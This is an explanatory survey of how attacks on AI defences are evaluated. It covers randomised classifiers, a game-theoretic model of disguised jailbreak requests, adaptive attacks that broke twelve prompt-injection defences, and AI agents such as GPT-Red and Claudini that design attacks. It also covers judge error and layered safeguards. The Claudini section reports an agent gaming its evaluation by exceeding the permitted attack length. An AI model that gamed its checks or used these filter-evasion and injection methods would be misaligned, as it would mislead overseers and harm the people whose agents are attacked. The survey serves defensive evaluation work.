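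Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin for each input to choose between f₁ and f₂. The ordinary risk is still 1/4. For an input at 0, the attacker has to choose a direction. Moving it to −1 fools only f₁, moving it to +1 fools only f₂, and no position fools both, so the attack works half the time. The inputs at −1 and +1 are easier targets because both classifiers answer −1 at 0, and the attacker can move them there and always succeed. The adversarial risk is therefore

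(1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1) = 3/4.

The attacker can also toss a coin. In the table below, the attacker always moves the inputs at −1 and +1 to 0, and the columns differ only in where it puts the inputs at 0.

| | 0 goes to −1 | 0 goes to +1 | A coin decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| f₂ | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Even mixture | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

An attacker who always moves 0 to +1 achieves a risk of 3/4 against the mixture, but a defender who knows this can switch to f₁ and cut the risk to 1/2. If the attacker tosses a coin instead, the defender can't lower the risk by switching. It is therefore an equilibrium for both sides to toss coins, with a value of 3/4. Without randomness, the risk would be 1 if the defender committed first and 1/2 if the attacker did.

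This equilibrium depends on the defender having only f₁ and f₂. A classifier that always answers +1 has an adversarial risk of 1/2, because the attacker cannot change its answer. No classifier, random or not, can do better, since the attacker can move every input to 0 and make the two labels indistinguishable. But the constant classifier's ordinary risk is also 1/2, twice that of f₁. Like the filter that blocks every message, it does well in this game only because the payoff doesn't measure usefulness.

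### When both sides may randomise

Von Neumann's theorem does not cover image classifiers directly, because their parameters and the attacker's changes vary continuously. Meunier and colleagues proved the corresponding result for them. Let μ be a probability distribution over classifiers, and let Q be any distribution of inputs that the attacker can produce by moving each real input, possibly at random, by at most a distance ε. Then

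min over μ of [max over Q of E(loss)] = max over Q of [min over μ of E(loss)].

Mathematicians call this a zero duality gap. (Strictly speaking, the minimum may be a value that the defender can approach but never quite reach.)

The assumptions are mild. The loss must lie between zero and some fixed maximum, and where it jumps, as at a decision boundary, it must take the higher value at the jump. Counting ties as errors ensures this if the classifier's score varies continuously with the input. Under these assumptions, the attacker always has an optimal strategy, and the defender has strategies arbitrarily close to optimal. If the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers, an exactly optimal mixture exists.

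The same paper also shows, usefully for testers, that an attacker who moves second against a fixed mixture gains nothing by randomising, because some fixed change to each input does at least as well. An attacker needs to randomise only when the defender can respond to the attack.

None of this gives a developer a usable equilibrium for a large model. Von Neumann's theorem already guarantees that an equilibrium exists for a chatbot game in which the attacker sends one message, because there are finitely many possible messages and finitely many settings of the model's stored parameters. But nobody can search a game of that size. If a message has up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages.

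Meunier and colleagues do offer an algorithm for mixing L classifiers that already exist. In each round it finds the attacker's best response to the current mixture, then shifts probability towards the classifiers that withstand it. After T rounds, the best mixture found is within

2δ + 2M√L / √T

of the optimum, where M is the largest possible loss and δ is the error in computing the attacker's best response. With four classifiers and M = 1, this bound needs 160,000 rounds to bring the second term down to 0.01. Every round also requires a near-perfect attack on every input in the data, which is usually an NP-hard problem. A weak attack makes δ large, and the guarantee then means very little.

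Training the classifiers along with the mixture is harder still. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that the heuristics Meunier and colleagues use for this may fail to find an equilibrium. They propose another method and prove that an idealised, continuous-time version of it converges, but the proof does not cover the step-by-step program they tested.

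The defender can do badly even at a known equilibrium. For example, the best mixture of filters A and B still lets through more than half of the attacks.

### What a random defence needs

A random defence works only if the attacker has to choose an input before learning which classifier the defender drew. In Kerckhoffs' terms, the probabilities are part of the machine, which the enemy may know, and the draw is the key. If the attacker sees the draw first, the loss changes from

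max over a of E[L(d, a)] to E[max over a of L(d, a)],

where the average is over draws of d. For the mixture of A and B, this raises the loss from 54.8% to 85.6%, which is worse than using A all the time. In the three-point example it raises the risk from 3/4 to 1.

If the draw is secret, a tester should use the first expression and look for the single input with the highest average success over draws. Some early tests used much weaker attacks. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) added random layers to image classifiers to protect them. One attack cut the accuracy of three undefended networks to 0%, but the same networks scored about 98% with random layers. The attacker in that test ignored the random layers, and in another test the attacker planned for only one fixed draw. According to *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*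 (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), later researchers overcame the defence by applying the same random transformations while they computed the attack.

Expected success on one try overstates the robustness of a randomised defence if the attacker can repeat an input and face a new draw each time. In the three-point example, an attacker who sends each moved input five times gets at least one wrong answer for 98% of inputs, which removes nearly all the benefit of randomising. Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in.

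A developer could draw the defence at random once per account rather than once per message, so that an attacker would gain nothing by repeating a message. But an attacker with time to experiment could then work out which defence the account has, and the loss would rise towards the higher figure.

### Do randomised classifiers hold up?

In principle, letting the defender randomise cannot raise the minimax value, because any fixed classifier is a random one that always makes the same choice, as *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) notes. The question is how much randomising lowers it.

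Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that some random mixture of classifiers always beats a fixed classifier. They proved that their game, in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing inputs, has no equilibrium in fixed strategies. The attack moves inputs of one class out of a strip beside the decision boundary, so the defender should assign that strip to the other class. This moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. They therefore argued that an attack designed to work on unknown classifiers always does worse than one tailored to a known classifier.

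They also proved that a defender can improve on any fixed classifier by sometimes using a second one, chosen as the best response to the attack on the first. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement of any particular size.

In their experiments, the mixture used an adversarially trained model, meaning one trained on attacked images, 80% of the time and a second model, trained on attacks against the first, the other 20%. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the mixture correctly classified 55% of attacked images, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained model alone. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 80%, three points lower than that model's.

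This gain came from testing against a weak attack. Pinot and colleagues used an attack that follows the slope of the classifiers' average loss. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that this attack can settle between the input changes that would fool each classifier and end up fooling neither, even when either one would be easy to fool alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps each change unless it raises the average accuracy. Against this attack, the mixture did worse than a single adversarially trained model on each of five network designs.

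The same two researchers then worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), η₁ and η₂ are the adversarial risks of the two classifiers. Let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same change. Mixing beats the better of the two classifiers if and only if

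P > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best mixture is then an even one, with a risk of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. In the three-point example both risks are 1 and P is 1/2, which gives 3/4 again. The second model of Pinot and colleagues had an adversarial risk of 1 while the first did not, and such a gap makes the condition hard to meet. (The attacker in this theorem pays no price for changing inputs, so it does not contradict the earlier one.)

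Randomizing between models usually helps the defender only a little in practice, because a change that fools one model often fools another. Suppose two classifiers each have a risk of 58%, and the attacker can fool them on the same inputs. If no single change fooled both, an even mixture would halve the risk to 29%. If some change fooled both on nine-tenths of those inputs, the risk would fall only to about 55%.

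Dbouk and Shanbhag used this theory to train mixtures that were about as robust as adversarially trained models and ordinary ensembles, with a fraction of the computation. An ordinary ensemble runs every member on each input, while a random mixture runs only one. Meunier and colleagues improved on adversarial training by slightly more than 1% on CIFAR-10, but training took about four times as long with two models and twelve times as long with four.

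Lucas and colleagues tested whether randomness was responsible for the robustness of three well-known defences. They fixed the random seed so that each defence added the same noise every time, then attacked both the fixed and random versions. One defence takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. Its two versions were about equally robust once the vote included five copies, compared with 100 in the original design. A second defence, which adds noise and then uses an energy-based model to clean the image, did almost equally well either way.

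The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. Its accuracy under attack was 88% in the original version, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and the same as the original with three. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of its robustness comes from cleaning the image. But the fall from 88% to 67% is large, and the experiment cannot show whether the varying noise gave real protection or inflated the original score by making the attack search less effective. This uncertainty supports their advice that anyone who publishes a random defence should also test a fixed version.

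A defender can also turn a random defence into a fixed one by drawing several random settings once and taking a majority vote across those same settings for every input. An attacker then gains nothing by retrying the same input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that if the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, the fixed defence has, with high probability, an adversarial loss closely related to that of the random one. For the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ messages above, however, that logarithm is about 11,500, so the theorem could require thousands of model runs per message.

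### A game of disguised requests

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply game theory to jailbreaks in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*. (They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*.) The attacker disguises a harmful goal with one or more "skills", such as writing the request as a poem. The defender's filter reads both the request and the model's answer. The attacker gains 1 if the filter lets the answer through and 0 otherwise.

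The defender has a limited budget c to divide among all pairs of a goal and a combination of skills. In the basic version, one unit of effort gives complete protection against one pair and no protection against any other. The defender commits first, and the attacker then chooses the least protected combination for each goal. Protecting some combinations of a goal better than others is therefore a waste, and the defender does best to cover every combination of the likeliest goal equally. If there are n combinations and the likeliest goal has probability p, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

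1 − (c/n) · p.

The attacker's advantage comes from n, the number of possible disguises. Ten skills give 10 single disguises, 45 pairs and 120 triples. With five equally likely goals and a budget of 5, the attacker succeeds 90% of the time with single skills, 97.8% with pairs and 99.2% with triples. Wu and colleagues argue that the defender eventually fails completely as disguises become more complex, but this also requires the number of skills to grow. With only ten skills, the number of disguises peaks at 252 for sets of five and falls to ten for sets of nine.

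Because a larger budget helps so little, they propose misleading the attacker instead. The defender might accept a harmful request but return a useless answer, so that a well-protected combination looks weak. If the attacker then concentrates on that combination, the defender can spend one unit per goal and leave the other combinations unprotected. In the example, five units would cover all five goals, and the attacker's success rate would fall from 90% to zero.

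Wu and colleagues prove that this defence is optimal, but only against an attacker who believes the false signal. An attacker who ignores it can choose any other combination and succeed 100% of the time, because the defender has left those unprotected. This is therefore a poor defence by the standard that the attacker knows the design. The deception is also hard to arrange, because an unprotected combination already looks as weak as possible. The decoy could at best look equally weak, unless the defender also made unprotected combinations look strong.

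Wu and colleagues used 100 harmful goals and ten skills. Their attack first sent five prompts for each combination to find the weakest ones, then used those to send 20 prompts per goal. An attempt succeeded if it passed the filter and another model rated the answer as at least slightly helpful to the goal. The rater agreed with human judges 89% of the time. To test the defence, they forced the attack to use the best-protected combinations. The last column below shows the original success rates reduced by the drops they report.

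| Target model | Best of four earlier attacks | Skills attack | Skills attack on the best-protected combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19% | 25% | 8% |
| Vicuna | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 45% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 52% | 31% |

These models are old, but the attack also succeeded on 48% of attempts against GPT-4.1 and 41% against Llama 4, both from 2025 and since superseded. The threshold for success was low. Successful answers from GPT-4 had an average rating of about 2.5 out of 5, between slightly and somewhat helpful. The last column is good evidence that the choice of disguise matters a great deal, but not that a defender could trick an attacker into making the wrong choice, because nobody in the experiment had to be deceived.

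The basic formula fits these results badly. It assumes that the budget is no larger than the number of combinations, so with ten skills and 100 equally likely goals it gives a success rate of at least 99%. The measured rates were between 21% and 52%. Wu and colleagues present the formula as a cautious bound, and their attack only approximated a best response, but the gap also suggests that, in practice, protection against one disguise extends to others. On GPT-3.5, the success rate rose from 20% with two skills to 45% with ten, as the theory suggests. Moving to pairs of skills more than quadrupled the number of combinations but only raised the rate to 50%.

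The most important assumption is how far protection spreads. If effort against one disguise protected equally against all the others, a single unit would cover a goal completely and n would drop out of the formula. A filter that recognises harmful answers might come fairly close, since some disguises change the request much more than the answer. Wu and colleagues also study a version that limits how much protection each combination can receive from effort spent on the others. They intend this limit to rule out a defence that covers everything at once, but such a defence remains possible because the limit does not restrict how many combinations one unit of effort can protect.

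In the more realistic version, elaborate disguises can also make answers less useful, so the attacker does best with a limited number of skills and the advantage no longer grows indefinitely. Neither version directly penalizes the defender for blocking harmless requests. The budget is meant to account for this, but nobody has measured this budget for a real model, so a developer cannot use the formula to predict an attack success rate.

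In the game, the attacker also knows from the start which combination is weakest, but a real attacker has to find out by trying. At five prompts per combination, this takes 50 prompts per goal for single skills, 225 for pairs and 600 for triples, so the search, like the defence, takes more work as the number of combinations grows. Limiting attempts would make the search much harder, although an attacker could still practise on a similar model without a limit.

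## How is the strongest attacker approximated in practice?

Nobody can try every attack that a chatbot's threat model permits, so testers search only part of the set 𝒜. If 𝒜′ is the part they cover, then

max L(d, a) over all a in 𝒜′ ≤ max L(d, a) over all a in 𝒜.

This is why a measured success rate is only a lower bound on the worst case. (For some models and narrow threat models, a mathematical proof can bound the loss from above.)

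Testers can tighten the bound by running several attacks and keeping the best result for each goal. Suppose one attack achieves goals 1 to 50 out of 100 and another achieves goals 41 to 80. Neither achieves more than 50% of the goals, but an attacker who uses both achieves 80%.

### Four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks on language models as a loop in which the attacker proposes inputs, scores them, selects the promising ones and uses the results to propose better ones. The main kinds of search differ in how they propose inputs and in what feedback they need.

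Gradient search needs the model's parameters. The tester chooses a loss, a number meant to be high when the attack succeeds, and computes its gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the loss fastest. For images, the usual method is to repeat the step

x ← P(x + η · g),

where x is the image, g is the gradient direction, η is the step size and P brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original. Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, so gradient attacks on language models have to convert each step back into whole tokens. One well-known method from 2023 takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise just 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider these attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

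Training an attacker with reinforcement learning requires only the target's responses and a score. Nasr and colleagues had an attacking language model make five attempts in a row, with feedback after each. They ran 32 of these sessions per example, then adjusted the attacker's parameters to favour whatever had scored well. The method's weak point is the score, which is only a proxy for success. Against one defence, the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo the phrase but revealed nothing about the defence.

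Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate texts, has a language model rewrite some of them, and returns the better versions to the pool. Tree search similarly branches out from promising candidates. Both need graded feedback, because a pass/fail result doesn't show which failed attempts came close. Nasr and colleagues had a second model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Even so, their evolutionary search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 permitted queries. Results also varied widely between runs, so a single run can make a defence look stronger than it is.

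Human attackers need only the access an ordinary user has, and they can change their whole approach after a refusal. But they are slow and expensive, their skill varies, and nobody can rerun a contest under identical conditions. If a group fails to break a defence, it may be because its members were beginners or lost interest.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Gradient search can fail in a way that makes a weak defence look strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on what it calls obfuscated gradients. Some of these defences used operations that have no derivative, some added randomness, and some put the image through so many steps that the gradient vanished or grew out of control. The classifiers were still easy to fool,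 but the standard search could no longer find the inputs that fooled them.

Obfuscated gradients were often simple to work around. For instance, a defence that cleans an image before classifying it usually returns something close to the original, so an attacker can run the cleaning step as normal but ignore it when computing the gradient. With this and similar techniques, Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences, cutting accuracy on attacked images to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% accuracy.

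Three checks can help reveal when a search for attacks has gone wrong. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed. An attacker with access to gradients should do at least as well as one without, and many small steps should do at least as well as a single large one. If a test fails any of these checks, its low success rate probably reflects a poor search.

By 2020 nearly all papers proposing such defences included adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, although almost all had already faced adaptive attacks from their own designers. Designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Others had chosen a loss that was a poor guide to success, so even the image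 with the highest loss could be one that the classifier still got right. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automatic test that runs four different attacks with fixed settings, so users cannot tune them badly. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it found lower accuracy under attack than the papers had reported in all but two cases. A version that needs slightly more computation did so in all but one. For 13 classifiers, accuracy was more than 10% lower than reported.

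One cause of the inflated figures was the scale of the classifier's internal scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves a classifier's decisions unchanged, but its confidence becomes so high that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found a published model for which almost every component of the gradient was zero for this reason, and dividing the scores by a constant made the attack far more effective. AutoAttack avoids the problem by using a loss that depends only on ratios of differences between scores.

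Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack, so their results are compatible with those of Tramèr and colleagues. AutoAttack optimises each image against the classifier being tested, but its method does not change to suit an unusual defence. Researchers can stop testing a defence that fails AutoAttack, but if it passes, someone who has studied the defence still needs to attack it.

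### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models then repeated many of the same mistakes. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked twelve published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

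The defences belonged to four groups. Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request) and RPO (which automatically searches for a protective prompt) changed the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained the model on known attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor were separate filters. Data Sentinel and MELON relied on a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. MELON, for example, runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task the second time. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material it read.

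Seven of these defences can protect different models on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks. The table gives the share of attack goals achieved and, in the last column, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
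|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Static attacks on AgentDojo had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a defence that is itself a model, while the adaptive search reached 96%. The attacks on the other four defences used reinforcement learning, on different benchmarks. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel was reported to miss almost no attacks, but the attacker evaded it and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

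The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so its results could not distinguish the defences. The adaptive search's results did, and they also show that some defences helped a little. PIGuard cut the success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71% and raised the median number of queries per successful attack from 13 to 46, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. Spotlighting appears to have helped GPT-5 Mini without a similar drop in completed tasks. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would succeed against that model too, but they did not test this.

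The team also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for 40 challenges, could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and did not know which defence, if any, they faced. Together, they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the automated search, participants collectively succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario.

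That comparison favours people because it counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search had only one run per scenario, and several independent runs would probably have improved its result. So the contest is good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that a single automated search misses, but weak evidence that an individual expert finds them.

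The study's rates also do not rank all twelve defences, because the team tested each one in isolation, with whichever attack seemed most likely to work, and mostly on that defence's original benchmark. The team gave the attacker generous computing resources to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take, so a casual attacker might do much worse.

Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted material, because in most of their scenarios the injected text could not have changed the plan. Their study therefore does not show that every kind of defence fails. However, the omitted systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

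### What changes the score when the defence stays the same

Testers can get very different results from the same defence by changing the attacker's budget. The number of attempts matters, as the Llama 2 comparison showed, and so does how the attacker uses them. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that a language model achieved more of its attack goals when it could read each response before writing the next attack than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The difference was especially large when the model had many queries. A report that states only the number of attempts therefore omits whether the attacker could learn from earlier responses, which also affects the result.

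The attacker's access has a similar effect. On Llama 3.3, Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it. Sampling settings determine whether retrying is worthwhile. If the model always gives its most likely answer, resending the same message produces the same response, so the attacker gains nothing.

A defence can look excellent or broken depending on whether testers count attempts or goals. In the public contest, only 0.3% of submissions succeeded against MELON on the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, but participants still beat the challenge.

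Errors by the automated judge can be just as large. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with the majority votes of people on 596 responses. Of the responses flagged by a classifier trained for the job, 83.5% were really harmful (its precision), and it flagged 97.4% of all the harmful responses (its recall). Three general chat models had precisions between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 65% down to 6%. The number of successes a judge counts is the true number times recall divided by precision, so for every 100 real successes in this set, the classifier would count about 117 and the chat model with the lowest recall fewer than 10.

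A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula from the first section for the true success rate:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (t − f).

In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long jailbreak conversations, the judge recognised 104 of 122 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless ones. Its share of recognised successes, t, is therefore about 85%, and its share of false alarms, f, is about 9.6%. With that judge, an observed rate of 60% would imply a true rate of 67%, and an observed rate of 10% would imply a true rate below 1%. The smallest rates, which developers most want to report, are the least trustworthy.

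The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every attack and model, which is doubtful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human ratings of 6,642 responses from five attacks on four open models. One automated judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model.

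This sample makes judges look worse than they would on all outputs, because it leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. But when one success per goal is enough, the flagged responses determine the measured success rate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. After 1,000 attempts per goal, the attacker would appear to succeed on about 63% of the goals even if the model had never given a harmful answer. In one comparison, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The 93% success rate that Feng and colleagues found for random changes after 1,000 attempts may therefore be partly due to judging errors. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand, so such errors are less likely to have inflated their results.

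### AI agents that design attacks

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used AI agents as attackers. These agents can read about a defence, write code and learn from failed attempts. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an early benchmark, tests whether agents can break published defences for image classifiers. The best agents succeeded 21% of the time on real defences and 75% on versions made as exercises.

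Agents have since improved on attacks that people designed. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 started with the code and results of 33 gradient attacks. It repeatedly wrote a new variant, ran it with a fixed amount of compute, and used the result to plan the next one. The target was an open OpenAI model that filters harmful messages. On 40 requests the agent had not seen, all about weapons of mass destruction, the best existing attack got past the filter 47.5% of the time, while the best attacks from two separate runs of the agent did so 75% and 80% of the time.

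In another experiment, agents developed attacks on unrelated models, using the artificial task of making a model output a random sequence of tokens. Two agents' best attacks then succeeded on all 50 prompt injections against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, while the best existing attack reached 82% even after automatic tuning. This test was easier than AgentDojo because the attacker only had to make the model output one particular word.

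The agents mostly combined published ideas and adjusted settings, and they did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. When one agent ran out of real improvements, it started gaming the evaluation, for example by exceeding the permitted attack length, but this did not help on the unseen requests. *Claudini* proposes attacks by such agents as the minimum test for any new defence. These results weaken the claim of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They do not refute it, because people still chose the loss, including the exact output to force, and Tramèr and colleagues regard that choice as the key part of an adaptive attack.

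*AutoRISE* (2026) gave its agent more freedom by letting it rewrite the whole program that generates attacks. The agent did better this way than when it could only adjust settings or choose from a library of strategies. Its attacks also worked on five families of models. But the comparison between levels of freedom used only one target, the older GPT-4.1, so the advantage may differ against stronger models.

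The strongest evidence that automated attackers have caught up with people comes from GPT-Red, a language model that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. Its training used about as much computing as one of the company's large post-training runs. GPT-Red can test drafts on the target before submitting an attack. After practising in a simulation, it got an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

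Wallace and colleagues then compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a large public contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. This result is not directly comparable with the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, in which people did better. Nasr and colleagues pooled everyone's attempts, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe their results as average success rates, so the 13% probably understates the best the crowd could do. GPT-Red's ability to query the target also matters. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people with a single attack but did much better once it could test its drafts.

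Automated attackers with enough computing power have overtaken typical human testers on set tasks, but nobody has shown that they can beat the pooled successes of several hundred people. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) notes that GPT-Red needed a budget comparable to that of fine-tuning a frontier model, and proposes an agent that aims to close the gap between cheaper search methods and trained attackers.

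A low success rate for these attackers is only a lower bound on the strongest attacker's success rate. GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, a since superseded model that OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model failed against about 0.05% of direct chat attacks and, depending on its version, 2.94% to 3.77% of attacks through tools and outside content. GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so its failures are weaker evidence about attackers who use those.

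An attacker can also score highly by repeating one trick. Early attackers that OpenAI trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore argues that evaluations should consider coverage, the range of techniques tried, as well as the success rate. If an attacker fails 1,000 times with variations on one idea, the tester has learned very little about the rest of 𝒜.

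## Can separate test results be combined to predict how layered defences perform?

Most of the tests described so far attacked one defence at a time, but developers usually put several around a system, so that an attack has to get past all of them. Engineers call this layered approach defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. A developer who has tested each layer separately would like to calculate how well the layers work together, because attacking every possible combination takes a lot of work.

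The usual method is to multiply the layers' miss rates. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, an attack should get past both only 1% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this rule for layers that fail independently. Independence means that when one filter misses an attack, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it. This is a strong assumption, because two filters trained on similar examples of harmful requests will probably both do poorly on a request that resembles none of those examples.

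In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) used the multiplication argument to design a seven-layer defence for government chatbots. After allowing for correlated failures, Patil estimated that the layers together would make successful attacks 10 to 100 times less likely than a single layer would. But Patil acknowledges that this allowance was itself an estimate. Three of the layers depend on understanding what a message means, so a message that sounds legitimate might get past all three.

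### The exact formula for two layers

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two layers on the same set of attacks, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share of attacks that both layers miss is then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This follows from scoring each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The joint miss rate is then the average of the product of the two layers' scores, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and a 0-or-1 score with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If ρ is zero, the joint miss rate is p₁p₂. If the layers tend to miss different attacks, ρ is negative and the joint miss rate is lower than p₁p₂.

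The same correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when each layer misses fewer attacks. At ρ = 0.4, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks jointly miss 4.6%, about five times the result of multiplying their miss rates. Two layers that each miss 1% jointly miss 0.41%, about 41 times the result of multiplying.

The formula is exact, but to measure ρ the developer has to run both layers on the same attacks, and that test already gives the joint miss rate. With three or more layers, even knowing the correlation of every pair is not enough to calculate how often all the layers fail together.

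### Gates on agent actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured these correlations for gates, which check each action an AI agent proposes before the action runs. A gate might stop an agent from deleting a company's database. Yang tested four language-model judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules on the same 1,119 actions, including 560 that a gate should block.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560 actions. If their misses were independent, they would jointly miss 1.1%, or about 6 actions. They actually missed 29, or 5.2%. Solving the formula for the correlation gives

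ρ = (0.0518 − 0.0111) / (0.1054 × 0.8946) ≈ 0.43.

A third judge from the same company missed 17% of the actions on its own. Adding it reduced the number of actions that every judge missed only from 29 to 26. If its misses had been independent of the other two judges' misses, about 5 would have remained.

Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent layers,

n = ln(P) / ln(g),

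where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The reasoning is that n independent layers, each with miss rate g, would jointly miss gⁿ, so the formula finds the n for which gⁿ equals P. For the two judges, n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054), or about 1.3. The developer pays for two judges and gets the protection of about one and a third. Two independent layers would score 2, and two layers with equal miss rates that always fail together would score 1. (If the miss rates differ, the lowest possible score is above 1, so Yang reports it beside each result.)

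Pairing a judge with the rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%, so multiplying the two rates gives a predicted joint miss rate of 1.4%, or about 8 actions. Together they missed 7, equivalent to about 2.1 independent layers. A plausible reason is that the rules look for patterns in the text while the judges interpret what the action would do, so different things make them fail.

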